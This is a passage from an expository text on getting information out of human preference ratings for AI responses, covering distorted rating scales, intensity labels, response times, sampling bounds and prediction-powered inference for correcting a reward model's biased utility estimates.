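Ratings can be informative even if each person uses the scale in an arbitrary way. In 2018 Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah proved this for raters who may distort the scale however they like, as long as they give better responses higher scores. In their basic case, two raters each score a different one of two responses, and chance decides who scores which. Rankings are useless here because nobody has seen both responses. But suppose we choose response A with probability (1 + score of A − score of B)/2, where scores run from 0 to 1. If a harsh rater would give the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.1, and a generous rater would give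 them 0.9 and 0.8, there are two possibilities:

- The harsh rater scores the better response and the generous one scores the worse. We choose correctly with probability (1 + 0.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2.
- The generous rater scores the better response and the harsh one scores the worse. We choose correctly with probability (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9.

The average is 0.55, and it is above one half for any such pair of raters, whereas always choosing the higher score would be right only half the time here. The advantage is small and is only in identifying which response is better, not by how much, so it doesn't show that distorted ratings recover total welfare.

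### Cheaper signs of intensity

Raters can also say how strongly they prefer a response without giving a number. For Meta's Llama 2, raters said whether their preferred response was significantly, somewhat, slightly or negligibly better, and the developers trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference was stronger.

Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, study a simpler label, a mark between two neighbours in a ranking showing that the lower one is worth at most a fraction α of the higher. If every rater's second choice is worth at most α times their favourite, plurality's distortion with ten responses is at most 22 for α = 1/2 and at most 3.5 for α = 0.1. Plurality doesn't use the marks, so the improvement comes entirely from the strong preferences.

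Optional marks can't improve the worst case, because raters may not make any. But when raters do make them, a lottery that ignores them can have a distortion on the order of √m times higher than necessary. Even if raters must mark every such gap, the distortion is at least of order m^(5/4) for deterministic rules and still of order √m for lotteries. In theory, coarse labels like these therefore help much less than a few well-chosen ratings.

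Response times could help with a different problem, that comparisons alone can't separate a rater's intensity from their care, which β measures. In a common model of decision-making, the drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates at a rate v, which is proportional to the difference in utility, until it reaches a boundary a, which reflects caution. With suitable units,

probability of choosing the better response = σ(2av)

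average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose two raters both choose A over B 73% of the time, so that av is 0.5 for each. One has strong preferences and decides hastily (v = 1, a = 0.5), while the other is nearly indifferent but careful (v = 0.25, a = 2). The careful rater takes 16 times as long on average, which shows the difference between them. In practice, reading speed, distractions and the length of the responses also affect the time, and the comparison assumes that evidence is equally noisy for everyone.

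Halpern and colleagues describe two other options that require only a little more from each rater. One is to have each rater make a second comparison, which helped identify the best response in the earlier example with 101 responses. In models where utility depends on a few known features, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to identify how preferences vary across the population.

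The other option is to ask raters for the best of three responses. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. If they are all indifferent, each response wins a third of the three-way choices. If half rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, then B never wins. Three-way choices can therefore distinguish cases that look the same in pairwise choices, but we still have to assume how utilities translate into choices.

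### Rating by a random sample

If a random sample of raters accurately rates every response, their average ratings are close to those of the whole population, however large it is. With ten responses and utilities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 300 raters are enough for all ten averages to be within 0.1 of the population averages with 95% probability. Choosing the response with the highest average then loses at most 0.2 in mean welfare, while plurality can lose up to 0.5. A guarantee on distortion needs a larger sample because the best mean welfare may be only 0.1. With 5,000 raters, the distortion is at most about 2.

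Predictions can make a small sample go further. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses real observations to correct the average error of a model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a utility for all n raters, and a random sample of s of them also give real ratings. The corrected estimate of response a's mean welfare is

(1/n) × [sum of ûᵢ(a) over all raters] + (1/s) × [sum of uᵢ(a) − ûᵢ(a) over the sample]

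The first part is the average prediction, and the second is an estimate of how far that average is from the truth. The result is exactly right on average over random samples, even if the predictions are badly biased, disagree with the rankings, or don't sum to 1.

In the earlier example of a length bonus, the model gave the long response a mean utility of 0.52 when the true value was 0.42. The error was the same for every rater, so a single real rating would correct it. Now suppose there are 10,000 raters with the same mix of preferences, and the error also varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a sample of 100, the real ratings are on average 0.095 below the predictions. The calculation is then:

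| | Estimated mean utility of the long response | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 0.52 | Does not measure the bias |
| Corrected with 100 ratings | 0.52 − 0.095 = 0.425 | 0.1/√100 = 0.01 |
| 100 ratings alone | About 0.42 | 0.2/√100 = 0.02 |

The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.44. The two responses' utilities sum to 1, so the short one is clearly better. Without predictions, the same precision would take about 400 ratings.

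The number of ratings saved depends on how much the model's errors vary between raters, not on their average size. If the errors vary more than the utilities do, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the ratings alone. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from the sample. This factor shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative.

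The method corrects only the average error across the people and prompts sampled. Suppose a group is half beginners and half experts, and the model overrates a detailed response by 0.2 for beginners and underrates it by 0.2 for experts. The average error is zero, so the method changes nothing. This is fine for choosing one response for the whole group, but not for giving beginners and experts different responses. The remaining errors could also distort the first-place rule, which counts only the raters who rank a response first. If most of these are experts, the model understates the response's first-place welfare even though it predicts the total correctly. The developer would have to sample each response's supporters and each small group separately.

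The same problem is larger for prompts, because developers can't collect ratings for every one. If a model overrates long answers to factual questions and underrates long essays, an average correction for length could be wrong for both. Choosing the response with the highest corrected score still favours overrated responses, so developers need new ratings of the chosen responses. The method also can't correct mistakes that the raters share.
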